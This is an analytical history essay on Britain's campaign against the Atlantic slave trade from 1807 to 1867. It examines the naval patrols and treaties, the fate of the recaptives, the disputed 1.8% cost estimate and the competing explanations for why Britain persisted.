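# Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade as evidence that moral values shape history

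## What Britain did against the slave trade, 1807 to 1867

Between 1807 and 1867 Britain ended its own part in the Atlantic slave trade and then used warships, treaties, money and threats to make other countries do the same. Writers on what drives history cite the campaign because Britain seems to have spent heavily for decades on a moral cause. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that it cost about 1.8% of national income a year. The philosopher William MacAskill cites it in *What We Owe the Future* to argue that values as well as interests shape events.

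Britain had a great deal to lose by banning the slave trade. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Other counts are somewhat lower. Burroughs (2015), in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, gives roughly 45% of captives for the 1780s and 1790s. Portuguese traders carried more people over the whole life of the trade, and *Atlantic Cataclysm. Rethinking the Atlantic Slave Trades by David Eltis*, History Reclaimed's review of Eltis's 2025 book, limits British dominance to the years from 1730 to 1800. But on any of these counts, Britain was one of the trade's two largest carriers when it banned the trade in 1807.

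### Abolition, emancipation and suppression

Abolition here means ending the slave trade by law. Parliament banned the trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and the entire trade in 1807, with effect from January 1808. The 1807 act did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. A British captain who continued trading risked losing his ship and paying £100 for every captive found aboard, and from 1811 he also risked fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony.

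A generation later, in 1833, Parliament enacted emancipation, the freeing of enslaved people in most British colonies. It voted the slave owners £20 million in compensation and made the former slaves work for their old masters until 1838.

Suppression was the naval and diplomatic effort to stop slave trading by other nations and any that British subjects still carried on in secret. It began about a quarter of a century before emancipation, so the Royal Navy was chasing foreign slave ships while British planters in Jamaica still legally owned slaves.

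### How a capture worked

While the war with Napoleon lasted, the navy needed no special powers to seize French, Dutch and Spanish slavers, because they were enemy ships. It also stopped American and Danish slavers, without legal authority, arguing that their own governments had outlawed the trade. These seizures ended with the peace. In December 1817 Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, ruled against a British warship that had seized a French slaver, the *Louis*. He held that Britain had no general right to search foreign ships in peacetime, so from then on it needed each country's consent.

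After that date, a capture typically began when a cruiser of the West Africa Squadron, the Royal Navy ships stationed off West Africa to intercept slavers, sighted a suspicious ship and caught up with it. A boarding party checked the ship's flag and papers. If its country had signed a treaty giving Britain the right of search, the officers could search the hold. Otherwise, they had to let the ship go, even if they suspected it was carrying enslaved people. When they found grounds for a seizure, they sent the ship to a court, most often at Freetown in the British colony of Sierra Leone.

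Britain made treaties from 1817 with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, and later with Brazil, that sent the cases of captured ships to courts of mixed commission. Officials from Britain and the other country sat together on these courts, with an arbitrator to break deadlocks. The courts could condemn the ship and free the captives, but they could not punish the crew. Martinez (2008) has argued that they played a surprising and forgotten part in ending the trade. Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, notes that most scholars have thought they deterred nobody. Britain also had its own vice-admiralty courts, which were maritime courts with no foreign members, and Bethell (1966), in *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, shows that captors increasingly used them after 1839. The mixed commissions freed about 84,700 people, and the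 British courts freed about 75,600.

When a court condemned a captured ship, the naval crew received prize money. But the captain was personally liable, and could be ruined, if the owners proved, honestly or not, that he had seized their ship illegally. Condemned ships were sold, and the navy bought some of the fast ones. One of these, the *Black Joke*, formerly the Brazilian slaver *Henriquetta*, became the squadron's most successful cruiser around 1830. A ship sold whole could go straight back to slaving, so Britain pressed for a rule that the court should have it broken up. Spain agreed in 1835, but Portugal and Brazil refused.

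The captives usually stayed on board throughout the trial. At Rio de Janeiro and Havana that could take weeks, and armed parties from the shore sometimes tried to recapture them. The voyage from Bonny, in what is now Nigeria, to the court in Sierra Leone could take nearly as long as the voyage to the eastern Caribbean, and people died at about the same rate on both.

### What happened to the people taken off the ships

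Officials called the survivors Liberated Africans, or recaptives. Under the 1807 act, they could be enlisted in the armed forces or apprenticed for up to fourteen years, and the law would treat the apprenticeship as if they had chosen it. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) uses the court registers to trace what happened to them. It counts 180,969 recaptives across all governments between 1800 and 1863. Britain had some control over the fate of 156,000 of them.

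Freetown received 99,466 people from captured slave ships. The armed forces could claim able-bodied men before anyone else did, and they took 2,211 people, including over a hundred women and girls, from the 7,833 who landed there before 1816. Many went to the West India regiments, which had filled their ranks mainly with slaves before 1807. Recruitment continued at a lower rate in peacetime, and the army may have taken as many as 12,000 people from Sierra Leone in total.

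Apprenticeship at Freetown was milder in practice than the act allowed. Adults typically served about three years, and small children far longer. By 1818 only 9% of the colony's 6,406 Liberated Africans, not counting soldiers, were apprentices, and nearly all of these were children. Most of the rest lived in villages outside the town, on poor soil, and largely ran their own affairs. Some whose homes were nearby went back to them.

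Liberated Africans fared worse across the Atlantic. In Tortola and the Bahamas, fourteen-year apprenticeships were the norm until 1828. In Cuba, the colonial government kept most of the people whom the Havana court had declared free, and they lacked even a slave's right to buy his freedom. After 1838, former slaves in the British Caribbean began leaving the sugar estates, and the planters wanted replacements. Few Liberated Africans volunteered, so between 1842 and 1863 British officials sent more than 30,000 to the West Indies from Sierra Leone, St Helena and Rio de Janeiro without their consent. Officials often made the decision before the Africans had left the slave ship.

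Some historians have called this a new slave trade. Burroughs doubts that one can clearly distinguish the recaptives' liberty from the bonded labour they would have faced if the slavers had got through. That seems right for recaptives in Havana but too strong for those in the villages behind Freetown. It is also hard to argue that the whole campaign was meant to supply labour, since Domingues da Silva and colleagues calculate that fewer than a third of the people under British control ever worked in the Caribbean export sector.

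### Flags, papers and empty holds

Slavers evaded the patrols mainly by carrying several flags and sets of documents. A captain showed whichever suited the ship's position and the treaties then in force. As long as one seafaring country refused to let Britain search its ships, any slaver could pose as one of that country's ships when a British cruiser approached.

British diplomats therefore spent decades seeking two concessions. Mutual search allowed each signatory's warships to stop and search ships under the other's flag. An equipment clause allowed a court to condemn a ship plainly fitted out for slaving even if it had no captives on board. Without that clause, a slaver could lie off the coast with its irons and extra water casks in full view, wait for the patrol to move on, and then load captives. The clause mattered greatly because only about one in three of the slave ships that navies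 seized after 1807 had captives on board. Spain accepted an equipment clause in 1835.

Other governments promised to end the trade more readily than they agreed to let Britain search their ships. By Kaufmann and Pape's account, the United States made such a promise in 1808, France in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. But governments saw searches as a surrender of sovereignty and suspected a British scheme to control the seas. France granted mutual search in 1831 and forced its suspension in 1845, after years of public anger over stopped French merchant ships. The United States refused to allow searches. In 1841 Britain claimed a lesser "right of visit", to check whether a ship flying the American flag was entitled to do so, but backed down when Washington objected.

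Brazil had promised to end its slave trade by 13 March 1830. According to SlaveVoyages, a database project that records individual slaving voyages, merchants rushed out ships to beat the deadline, and Brazil's 1831 enforcement law had little effect. From 1811 to 1850, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic, nearly as many as before Britain left the trade in 1807.

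### Escalation, 1835 to 1867

Britain responded to failure by sending more ships. Kaufmann and Pape count an average of fewer than ten off West Africa before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Wills (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, counts six ships in 1818 and 27 in 1848, while Burroughs puts the peak above 36. The counts differ, but all show a token force becoming substantial in the 1840s.

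Britain's legal methods also became more aggressive. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's agreement, and in 1842 Portugal signed the treaty Britain wanted. In 1845, when Brazil gave notice that it was ending its search agreement, Parliament passed a similar act against Brazilian ships. Naval officers also began attacking the trade on land. One of them, Joseph Denman, destroyed the barracoons (holding pens for captives) on the Gallinas river, south of Sierra Leone. According to the chronology on the naval history site pdavis.nl, the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, expressed doubt in an 1842 letter that such raids were legal, and a slave trader named Buron sued Denman for damages in a case that Denman did not win until 1848.

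The trade grew despite these measures. In 1846 Britain ended the duties that had favoured sugar from its own colonies. Planters in Brazil and Cuba expanded production to meet the new demand, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s. In 1850 Parliament rejected a motion to withdraw the squadron.

That June, in what amounted to a short undeclared war, the navy entered Brazilian territorial waters and harbours, burned slave ships, and destroyed slaving depots on shore. By the end of the year the Brazilian authorities had started arresting slavers, and within about two years the largest branch of the trade had ended.

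The slave trade to Cuba continued. In 1858 the British navy began searching ships in Cuban waters, but it withdrew because the American reaction raised fears that the United States would seize the island. In April 1862, during the American Civil War, Lincoln's government signed a treaty with Britain allowing mutual search, so the American flag no longer protected the many slavers who had used it. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867, the year of the last known transatlantic slaving voyage.

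Sources give different dates for the squadron. Some accounts begin in 1808, when the first ships were sent out to enforce the new act. Wills names a first commodore in 1818, Kaufmann and Pape give 1819 to 1869, and Burroughs dates a permanent squadron from 1819 to 1870. The Admiralty also merged it with the Cape of Good Hope station for most of the 1830s and again from 1857 to 1860. The campaign began before the permanent squadron existed, and figures for the two do not always cover the same years.

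### How much the patrols achieved

*The British War on Slavery* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the usual totals of about 1,600 ships captured and 150,000 people freed. Burroughs puts the number of people freed at about 160,000, and counts that include other navies are higher.

These numbers are small compared with the size of the trade. Slavers landed about 2.8 million people in the Americas after 1807, and Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that all the navies together diverted about 6% of the captives. They add that much of the trade was still legal in the early decades, and that leaving out those years would roughly double the share. Even so, they judge that the squadrons "never came close to achieving their objective".

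Besides the captures themselves, the risk of losing a ship made slaving more expensive and prevented some voyages. Burroughs cites a calculation by the economic historian E. Phillip LeVeen that the patrols spared 660,000 people the crossing. That figure depends on a guess about how much the trade would have grown without the patrols, and Burroughs also reports a much lower figure from Eltis, 213,000 for the years after 1830. Contemporaries worried that outlawing the trade also drove captains to pack more people into worse ships.

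Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. They attribute the rest to France and the United States, which decided on their own to stop importing slaves. Eltis, who has spent his career measuring the trade, thinks British cruisers may have limited its growth but could not end it while governments in the Americas protected the buyers. In his account, the change came when those governments acted. His *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (2007) dates the collapse to the Brazilian arrests at the end of 1850.

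Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The 80% covers everything Britain did, including the coercion of Brazil, whereas the 6% measures only what warships caught at sea. One can accept that the patrols mostly failed and still hold that British pressure ended the trade. Eltis's own evidence supports part of that claim. Slave prices were at record highs when the trade stopped, so it ended because it was suppressed, not because of a lack of buyers.

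How far Brazil and Cuba were acting under British orders remains in dispute. The timing is strong evidence in Brazil's case, since British warships were in its harbours in June and arrests followed by the end of the year. SlaveVoyages, however, credits a Brazilian government that had by then become strong enough to enforce its own law. The claim is weaker for Cuba. Britain had pulled back from Cuban waters in 1858 for fear of the Americans, and it succeeded there only after the American Civil War had changed who governed in Washington.

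## How much the campaign cost, and what the 1.8% figure counts

The 1.8% of national income a year is mostly an estimate of business that Britain gave up. The ships, courts and diplomats account for about one thirty-sixth of it. Kaufmann and Pape list eight losses, each as a yearly average for 1808 to 1867. They give only the amounts, so the last two columns below add the kind of loss and the British policy that caused it.

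| Source of loss | % of national income a year | Kind of cost | Policy behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05 | Public money spent | Suppression |
| Indemnity to planters | 0.09 | Public money spent | Emancipation |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Opportunity cost | Abolition and emancipation |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Opportunity cost | Abolition |
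| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Opportunity cost | Abolition |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Opportunity cost | Abolition and emancipation |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Opportunity cost | Abolition and emancipation |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Extra money paid by consumers | Abolition and emancipation |
| Stated total | 1.78 | | |
| Actual sum of the rows | 1.95 | | |

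The table's rows differ from its stated total by 0.17, exactly the size of the row for West African exports. Nothing printed with the table explains the gap, and the publisher's page for Kaufmann and Pape's article shows no correction. The table's source line reads only "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which does not appear in their list of references. The gap matters little, since either total is close to 2%. The bigger problem is that their discussion of costs does not show how they calculated any of the rows.

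Public spending comes to 0.14%. Consumers paid another 0.24% through higher sugar prices, measured against a guess at what sugar would have cost if the West Indies had kept importing slaves. The other 1.57% is opportunity cost (income Britain gave up), nearly all of it from lost trade.

Only the first row is the cost of suppression. Abolition accounts for at least 0.72%, the combined figure for the slave trade and West African exports. Another 1.09% comes from the decline of West Indian sugar. Abolition and emancipation both contributed to that decline, and the table does not separate their effects. So a government that wanted to stop chasing foreign slavers in 1840 could have recalled the navy and saved about 0.05% of national income. To recover much of the rest, Parliament would have had to restore the slave trade, as France did in 1802.

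### The indemnity as a worked example

The indemnity is the easiest row of Kaufmann and Pape's table to recalculate. Marginal Revolution puts the £20 million at about 5% of a year's national income, or 0.083% a year over sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt of £800 million at about 225% of national income, which implies an income of about £356 million. £20 million is 5.6% of that, or 0.094% a year over sixty years, which rounds to the 0.09 in their table.

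Some of this money stayed in Britain. The historical geographer Alan Lester points out in *British Reparations for Trans-Atlantic Slavery* (2025) that the investors behind the plantations often lived there. Taxpayers paid to compensate them, but this moved money from some Britons to others, so it did not make the nation poorer by that amount.

The sugar row has the same problem. Kaufmann and Pape report that between 1835 and 1846 the duties protecting colonial sugar cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. Eleven years at £5 million is £55 million. Spread over sixty years, at the same level of national income, that is about 0.26% of national income a year, slightly more than the whole sugar row. Some of the extra money consumers paid went to the planters the duties protected, some of whom were also in Britain.

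### Lost trade and lost income

Kaufmann and Pape are right to count the income forgone by giving up a profitable trade as a cost, even if nobody pays anything. They define a costly international moral action as one that, on balance, harms the material interests of the acting state's citizens, and forgone income harms those interests.

But lost trade can overstate lost income, because owners and workers can turn to other business. Suppose a Liverpool shipowner made 10% a year on slaving voyages, and after 1807 used the same money to carry timber and made 8%. The owner would have lost two percentage points of return, not the whole value of the voyages. The sailors and the workshops that supplied trade goods would also have found some other work. The trade rows measure a loss to the nation only if they subtract what the ships, money and workers went on to earn. Kaufmann and Pape mention no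 such deduction.

Some evidence suggests that British shipping adjusted easily. The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *The Royal Navy's Campaign Against the Slave Trade*, says that few British shipowners broke the 1807 law because most could find legitimate and fairly profitable business in a booming Atlantic economy. *Imperial Measurement*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, applies the same reasoning to the dispute over how much Britain gained from slavery. It argues that without the slave trade "something else would have existed instead", and that this might have been more productive. This reasoning lowers the estimate of Britain's gains from the slave trade, but it also lowers the estimated cost of giving the trade up by the same amount.

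The adjustment was probably incomplete, though. In 1805–06 British West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of national income, and the islands' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21%. Over the thirty-five years after abolition their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world production dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. If British planters had been able to go on buying captives, British exporters and shippers would have shared in that growth. Eltis, in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, also rejects the idea that Britain stood to gain from abolition. He argues that Britain left the trade just as it was becoming important to the world economy, when labour was in great demand.

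So the cost of the lost trade lies between zero and 1.49%, the sum of the four trade rows. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because investors had sixty years to move their money, and by the 1860s hardly anyone who had lost a job in the slave trade was still working.

### The comparison with foreign aid

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they compare their 1.78% figure with modern development aid. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied aid, which recipients need not spend on the donor's goods. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81%.

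These aid figures count only the money donors gave and leave out anything they might have earned by using it differently. The comparable British figure is 0.05% for suppression, or 0.14% with the indemnity. By that measure, Britain spent a smaller share of its income on ending the slave trade and slavery than the average rich country later gave in aid.

Britain's government did have far less to spend. Lester puts the indemnity at 40% of annual government revenue, so revenue was about £50 million, or roughly 14% of national income. Spending 0.14% of national income therefore took about 1% of government revenue each year for sixty years, which is a substantial commitment. But the claim that nothing since has cost as much depends on including lost trade in Britain's costs but not in the later costs they are compared with.

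### Profits, ships, lives and quarrels

Eltis made a comparison that doesn't require guessing what trade might have been. He found that, in absolute terms, the British spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as they had made in slave-trade profits over the same length of time before 1807. But the economy had grown in between, and Lester notes that Eltis went on to explain that the earlier profits had been a larger share of national income than the later spending was. In *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery*, the theologian Nigel Biggar (2021) gives the comparison without the words "in absolute terms", which makes the sacrifice look larger.

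The comparison also raises a doubt about the biggest row in the table. If suppression cost about as much as the slave trade had earned in profits, a row for lost profits alone should be near the 0.05% for suppression, but Kaufmann and Pape's row is eleven times that. Either British profits would have grown roughly tenfold after 1807, or Eltis counted far more suppression spending than Kaufmann and Pape did, or most of the row is wages and suppliers' sales rather than profit. The last seems most likely, since the row expressly includes supplies to slave traders. People could have replaced those earnings by working for someone else.

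Eltis calculates that at the peak, in the mid-1840s, about 15% of British warships in commission and nearly 10% of naval manpower were working against the slave trade. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose research Marginal Revolution summarises, put the peak slightly later, at over 14% of the fleet. Biggar gives a higher figure for manpower, over 13%. In most years the share was much smaller. The government cut the squadron in 1840, when it was assembling ships for the Opium War, and again during the Crimean War. Just after 1815 the squadron was no bigger than Britain would have needed to protect its own merchants on the West African coast, so at first it was hardly an extra cost. After an agreement with Britain in 1845, France doubled its own patrol to 28 ships, which took up a fifth of its naval resources, a larger share than Britain ever committed.

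Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease, which they equate to about 55,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States. Their count includes sailors, army garrisons in West Africa, inland expeditions and officials of the Sierra Leone court. Counts for the navy alone are lower. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* gives about 1,600 deaths, and Lambert gives more than 2,000 casualties, almost all fatal and almost all from tropical disease. He adds that a sailor was more likely to die on this patrol than on any other posting.

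The campaign also damaged Britain's relations with stronger countries. Kaufmann and Pape list war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. They think the most serious harm came from the quarrel with France over searches at sea. They argue that this quarrel helped to keep the two countries apart, so Britain turned to Russia in 1845. That encouraged the tsar to take the risks that led to the Crimean War. This argument depends on many steps, and the first is weak because Britain and France had already fallen out over Egypt and Syria in 1840.

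Britain also limited these risks. Lambert describes ministers who tried to end the slave trade without starting a major war, and who bullied Portugal in ways they would not have tried with the United States. When the French and the Americans objected strongly enough, Britain gave way.

### How 1.8% became the squadron's bill

In October 2023 Colin Kemp, a semi-retired management consultant, began raising money for a memorial to the West Africa Squadron in Portsmouth. According to Lester, Kemp said that at its busiest, in the 1840s, the squadron cost 2% of GDP and accounted for half of all naval spending. The *Daily Mail* supported the memorial, and in January 2024 it gave the cost as up to £50 billion in modern money.

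In an essay opposing the memorial, Lester traced the 2% to Kaufmann and Pape's table. The campaigners had rounded up the total and treated all of it as the cost of the squadron. Lester points out that only the first row includes the squadron, and that it is one fortieth of what they claimed. That row also covers diplomacy and the courts, so the squadron's own share was smaller still. The campaigners also wrongly presented a sixty-year average as a figure for the 1840s. A force with 15% of the warships and 10% of the men is very unlikely to have used half of the budget. However, Kaufmann and Pape made the confusion easy by heading the whole table as the costs of "suppressing the slave trade".

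The reported death toll grew in the same way. Kemp put naval deaths at 1,587. The *Mail* raised this to 17,000 by adding about 15,000 deaths from disease, although disease already accounts for nearly all the deaths in Lambert's much lower count.

Another popular claim is that Britain spent more on ending the slave trade than it had ever made from it. The broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson made this claim about the navy's operations in the *Sunday Times* in 2021. After a complaint, the paper added a note a year later saying that the consensus among historians was different.

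The claim returned in November 2026, when Commonwealth leaders were meeting in Antigua. Prospect's *Britain's reckoning with slavery* (2026) reports that the meeting came after Caribbean countries had demanded a formal British apology. The political scientist Doug Stokes argued that Britain eventually spent more on ending and suppressing slavery than it had gained from the trade, according to Jasper's *If Reparations Are 'Blackmail', What Was Slavery?* (2026). Jasper, who supports reparations, doubts the sum and asks what it would prove even if it were right.

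Eltis's figures do not support the claim about suppression. They show that Britain spent slightly less on suppression than it made in profits from the slave trade over a period of equal length, and by 1807 the British had been making those profits for at least a century and a half. Adding the indemnity would raise the spending, but the indemnity paid for emancipation, so a fair account would also have to include what Britons had earned from slave plantations.

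### Whether Britons knew the price

A cost shows commitment only if people expected and accepted it. Kaufmann and Pape require little here, only that many or most citizens knew the policy had costs, even if they had only a vague idea of how large.

Some supporters plainly did know. In a 1789 petition, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa if the slave trade ended, but thought it so inhumane that they wanted it ended anyway. Kaufmann and Pape infer that many of the other artisans and manufacturers who petitioned must have seen themselves in the same position. This is plausible, but they quote only the cutlers. They also note that in 1806 Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced its long-serving MP Banastre Tarleton, a well-known advocate for the West India planters, with a supporter of abolition.

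Parliament knew the indemnity would be expensive. Taxes were already high, MPs were calling for relief, and paying it off was projected to require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years. The government borrowed the money instead and, according to Marginal Revolution, made the last payments on that debt in 2015, so later generations paid part of the cost.

The indemnity is weaker evidence of what abolitionists were willing to pay. Most of them opposed it because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person, and working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters out of their taxes. It passed largely because upper-class MPs did not want to set a precedent against private property. But some leading abolitionists accepted it. Thomas Clarkson, one of the movement's founders, defended the £20 million as "money well paid" for the planters' cooperation, in a passage Biggar quotes. The dying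 William Wilberforce, who had led the cause in Parliament, thanked God that England was willing to give it.

The sugar duties are better evidence of what the wider public would tolerate. Four years of high sugar prices cost about as much as the entire indemnity, and everyone who bought sugar paid. It became clear in the debates of the early 1840s that free workers did not grow sugar as cheaply as slaves. The radical politicians Richard Cobden and John Bright complained that the price hurt the working classes and that the patrol was an extortionate waste. Consumers bore the cost for eleven years before Parliament equalised the duties in 1846.

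The lost trade was much harder to foresee. Abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each new step. They expected other countries to follow Britain quickly, in which case British planters and merchants would have lost little trade to foreign rivals. They also expected free-grown sugar to be as cheap as slave-grown. Their opponents warned loudly, and correctly, that they were wrong. But an MP who voted for abolition in 1807 believing the rest of Europe would soon follow had not agreed to sixty years of losses on the scale in the table.

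By the 1840s those hopes had publicly failed, so the MPs who voted then to keep the squadron knew far more about what they were paying for. But abolition and emancipation had already happened, and these MPs were agreeing only to keep paying for the patrols, a cost included in the smallest row of the table.

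## Why Britain persisted: the evidence of politics, votes and economic interest

By the 1840s Britain was spending money and losing lives on the patrols, yet the slave trade was still growing. Foreign critics suspected that Britain was benefiting somehow. Historians have since proposed several possible benefits, from relief at shedding a failing sugar economy to the beginnings of an African empire. Most of these explanations fit only some decades of the campaign.

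### Was slavery already losing its value?

The best-known economic explanation is the decline thesis. Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian who later became prime minister, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up first the slave trade and then slavery because its slave colonies were losing their economic value. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, says that the economic explanation has become the general consensus of this century. It has much less support among specialists, and Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited.

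Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) did the most to weaken the argument that economic decline explains abolition. The title refers to Parliament's destruction of a thriving business. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked between 1803 and 1807, while Parliament was moving against the slave trade, and world sugar output reached a new high in 1805. Eltis's evidence on the demand for labour supports the same conclusion. Even Radburn, who thinks abolition served British power, describes the slave system of 1787 as enormous, thriving and profitable in *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*.

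Williams still has defenders, including the economic historian Joseph Inikori. A narrower version of his argument has lasted better than the original. Sugar prices were low just before 1807, and David Ryden has argued that the planters' distress weakened their resistance. That could help explain why they lost when they did, but a few bad years in a growing industry do not explain why anyone wanted to abolish its labour supply.

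The economic explanation is stronger for emancipation. The sugar colonies were in trouble by 1833, though largely because abolition had cut off their supply of captives. Leon Ablan (2024) found that the more constituents an MP had who owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts, the more likely he was to vote to end slavery. Leon Ablan argues that revolts lowered the value of slaves, so the owners had less to lose. If that is right, people who rebelled in the Caribbean changed votes at Westminster by reducing what their owners stood to lose.

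None of this helps explain suppression. If Britain had lost its stake in West Indian sugar, it should have wanted cheap sugar from Brazil and Cuba and friendly relations with its customers there. Williams's reasoning better explains the MPs who wanted to recall the squadron than those who kept it.

### Rival planters, sea power and Africa

British planters wanted their competitors' supply of captives cut off, so the West India interest, the lobby of planters, merchants and shippers, supported aggressive naval action. Ministers made a wartime version of this argument in Parliament when they presented the 1806 ban on slave trading to captured colonies as a way to avoid strengthening islands that Britain would probably have to return to France. Kaufmann and Pape think this deceived nobody. When a peer accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of using the national interest as a cover for abolition,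 Grenville replied that he would be glad if it were so.

Britain put heavy pressure on the foreign slave trade only from the late 1830s, and by then British West Indian planters had almost no political influence. Estimates of their firm support in the Commons range from 35 to 56 MPs in the mid-1820s and from 12 to 19 in 1833. For nearly everyone else in Britain, a shortage of slave labour in Cuba and Brazil meant more expensive sugar.

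Strategy alone can almost explain Britain's suppression of the trade up to 1814, since the navy would have attacked enemy slavers anyway. Earlier, naval arguments had mostly helped the slave trade's defenders. Petley (2015) describes how they appealed to the navy and national security, and how abolitionists adapted those appeals as war and revolution changed the colonies' situation. For instance, the defenders called the trade a "nursery for seamen", and Thomas Clarkson used ships' muster rolls to show how many seamen it killed.

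The strategic explanation is hard to sustain after 1815. The patrols gave Britain little military advantage, though the French and Americans suspected otherwise. Britain's West African bases lay thousands of miles from the main sea routes, since even ships bound for India sailed out towards Brazil. In 1849 and 1850 senior admirals were still complaining that the squadron took ships from more important duties.

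The case that ambitions in Africa motivated Britain gets stronger later in the nineteenth century. The historian Robin Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, reviews Richard Huzzey's *Freedom Burning*, a book about Britain's anti-slavery politics after emancipation. Huzzey focuses more on how Victorians thought than on exposing bad motives, and traces how anti-slavery and imperial expansion converged until each could be seen as the national interest. Radburn goes further and sees abolition as a cover for colonising Africa. Robert Tombs, a historian far more sympathetic to the campaign, concedes that action against slavery sometimes led to imperial rule.

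Kaufmann and Pape reply that the hoped-for growth in African trade never came, and that Lagos, annexed in 1861, was the first acquisition with much commercial promise. The bases proved useful in the scramble for Africa in the 1880s, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807. This answer is good for the early decades but weaker for the 1840s, because people can act in the hope of profits that never arrive, and British merchants were buying more and more West African palm oil. In 1841 the government backed an armed expedition up the Niger to open a trade route that would displace slaving. Disease killed many of its members, and it failed. But the plan came from Thomas Buxton, Wilberforce's successor as the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, so the commercial argument came largely from abolitionists trying to win over people who did not share their principles.

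Prestige became a reason to persist at about the same time. Napoleon's restoration of slavery in 1802 had already allowed Britons to treat abolition as proof of their moral superiority, and after thirty years of lecturing other governments, a retreat would have been embarrassing. Habit helped too. The Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from 1821, and Lord Palmerston, who ran foreign policy for most of the 1830s and was later prime minister, generally supported the cause. Prestige and habit help explain why Britain persisted in the 1840s and 1850s. But Britain's reputation could depend on fighting the slave trade only after it had spent years doing so, so prestige cannot explain how the campaign began.

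### What the Dissenters wanted

Kaufmann and Pape look to British domestic politics to explain why Britain persisted. Most educated Britons thought slavery wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but for decades they did nothing about it. This changed mainly because of Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, and evangelicals within the Church.

They believed in a God who intervened in history and punished nations as well as individuals. In the pamphlet that opened the mass campaign in 1783, Quakers asked whether "this great iniquity" could go unpunished. Britain had just lost its American colonies, and many people saw the defeat as the start of the punishment. In 1807 the abolitionist lawyer James Stephen asked why a country with such good institutions was suffering war and the threat of revolution, and answered that God was angry about Britain's conduct in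 Africa and the West Indies.

Dissenters also saw slavery as part of the same corrupt order that oppressed them at home. The law made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and it barred them from the universities and many public offices. The Church also owned two slave plantations on Barbados. West Indian planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries, while the colonial clergy looked on.

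Kaufmann and Pape explain the willingness to pay by the belief that the nation's survival depended on ending slavery, which made the price of sugar a minor matter. They call the motive parochial because it grew out of English religious quarrels more than concern for Africans as equals, and they note that abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. Wanting to escape God's punishment could even be called self-interest, but people feared punishment for the slave trade only because they believed it was a sin.

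### How a minority got its way

The three largest Dissenting denominations made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, so they needed help from politicians who cared much less about their programme to get it enacted. Kaufmann and Pape call this alliance a saintly logroll. In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The "Saints", as their opponents called the abolitionists in Parliament, had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed with each other about everything else. A ruling faction that adopted their cause instead gained legitimacy or a better chance of staying in office.

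Few Dissenters could vote in 1807, so abolition offered politicians legitimacy rather than many votes. Wilberforce could count on about thirty committed MPs, but the petitions of 1791–92 had carried some 390,000 signatures. That was nearly a fifth of the adult male population and more people than had elected the Parliament that received them. Conservatives under pressure for reform found abolition the easiest demand to grant because the damage would fall mostly overseas. Widening the vote would threaten their own seats, and the king opposed civil rights for Catholics.

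The account explains the delay well. Revolutionary France abolished slavery, which made the cause look Jacobin, and Parliament rejected one bill after another from 1793 to 1805. The eventual success is slightly harder to explain this way. Kaufmann and Pape describe a Tory elite gaining respectability at little sacrifice, but by their own chronology the government that passed abolition was a coalition dominated by Whigs, who already favoured it. The coalition took office because the previous prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806.

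The demand for suppression came soon afterwards. In June 1814 abolitionists gathered 750,000 signatures to make the government seek a general ban at the peace negotiations. Ministers did so at Vienna, with little result.

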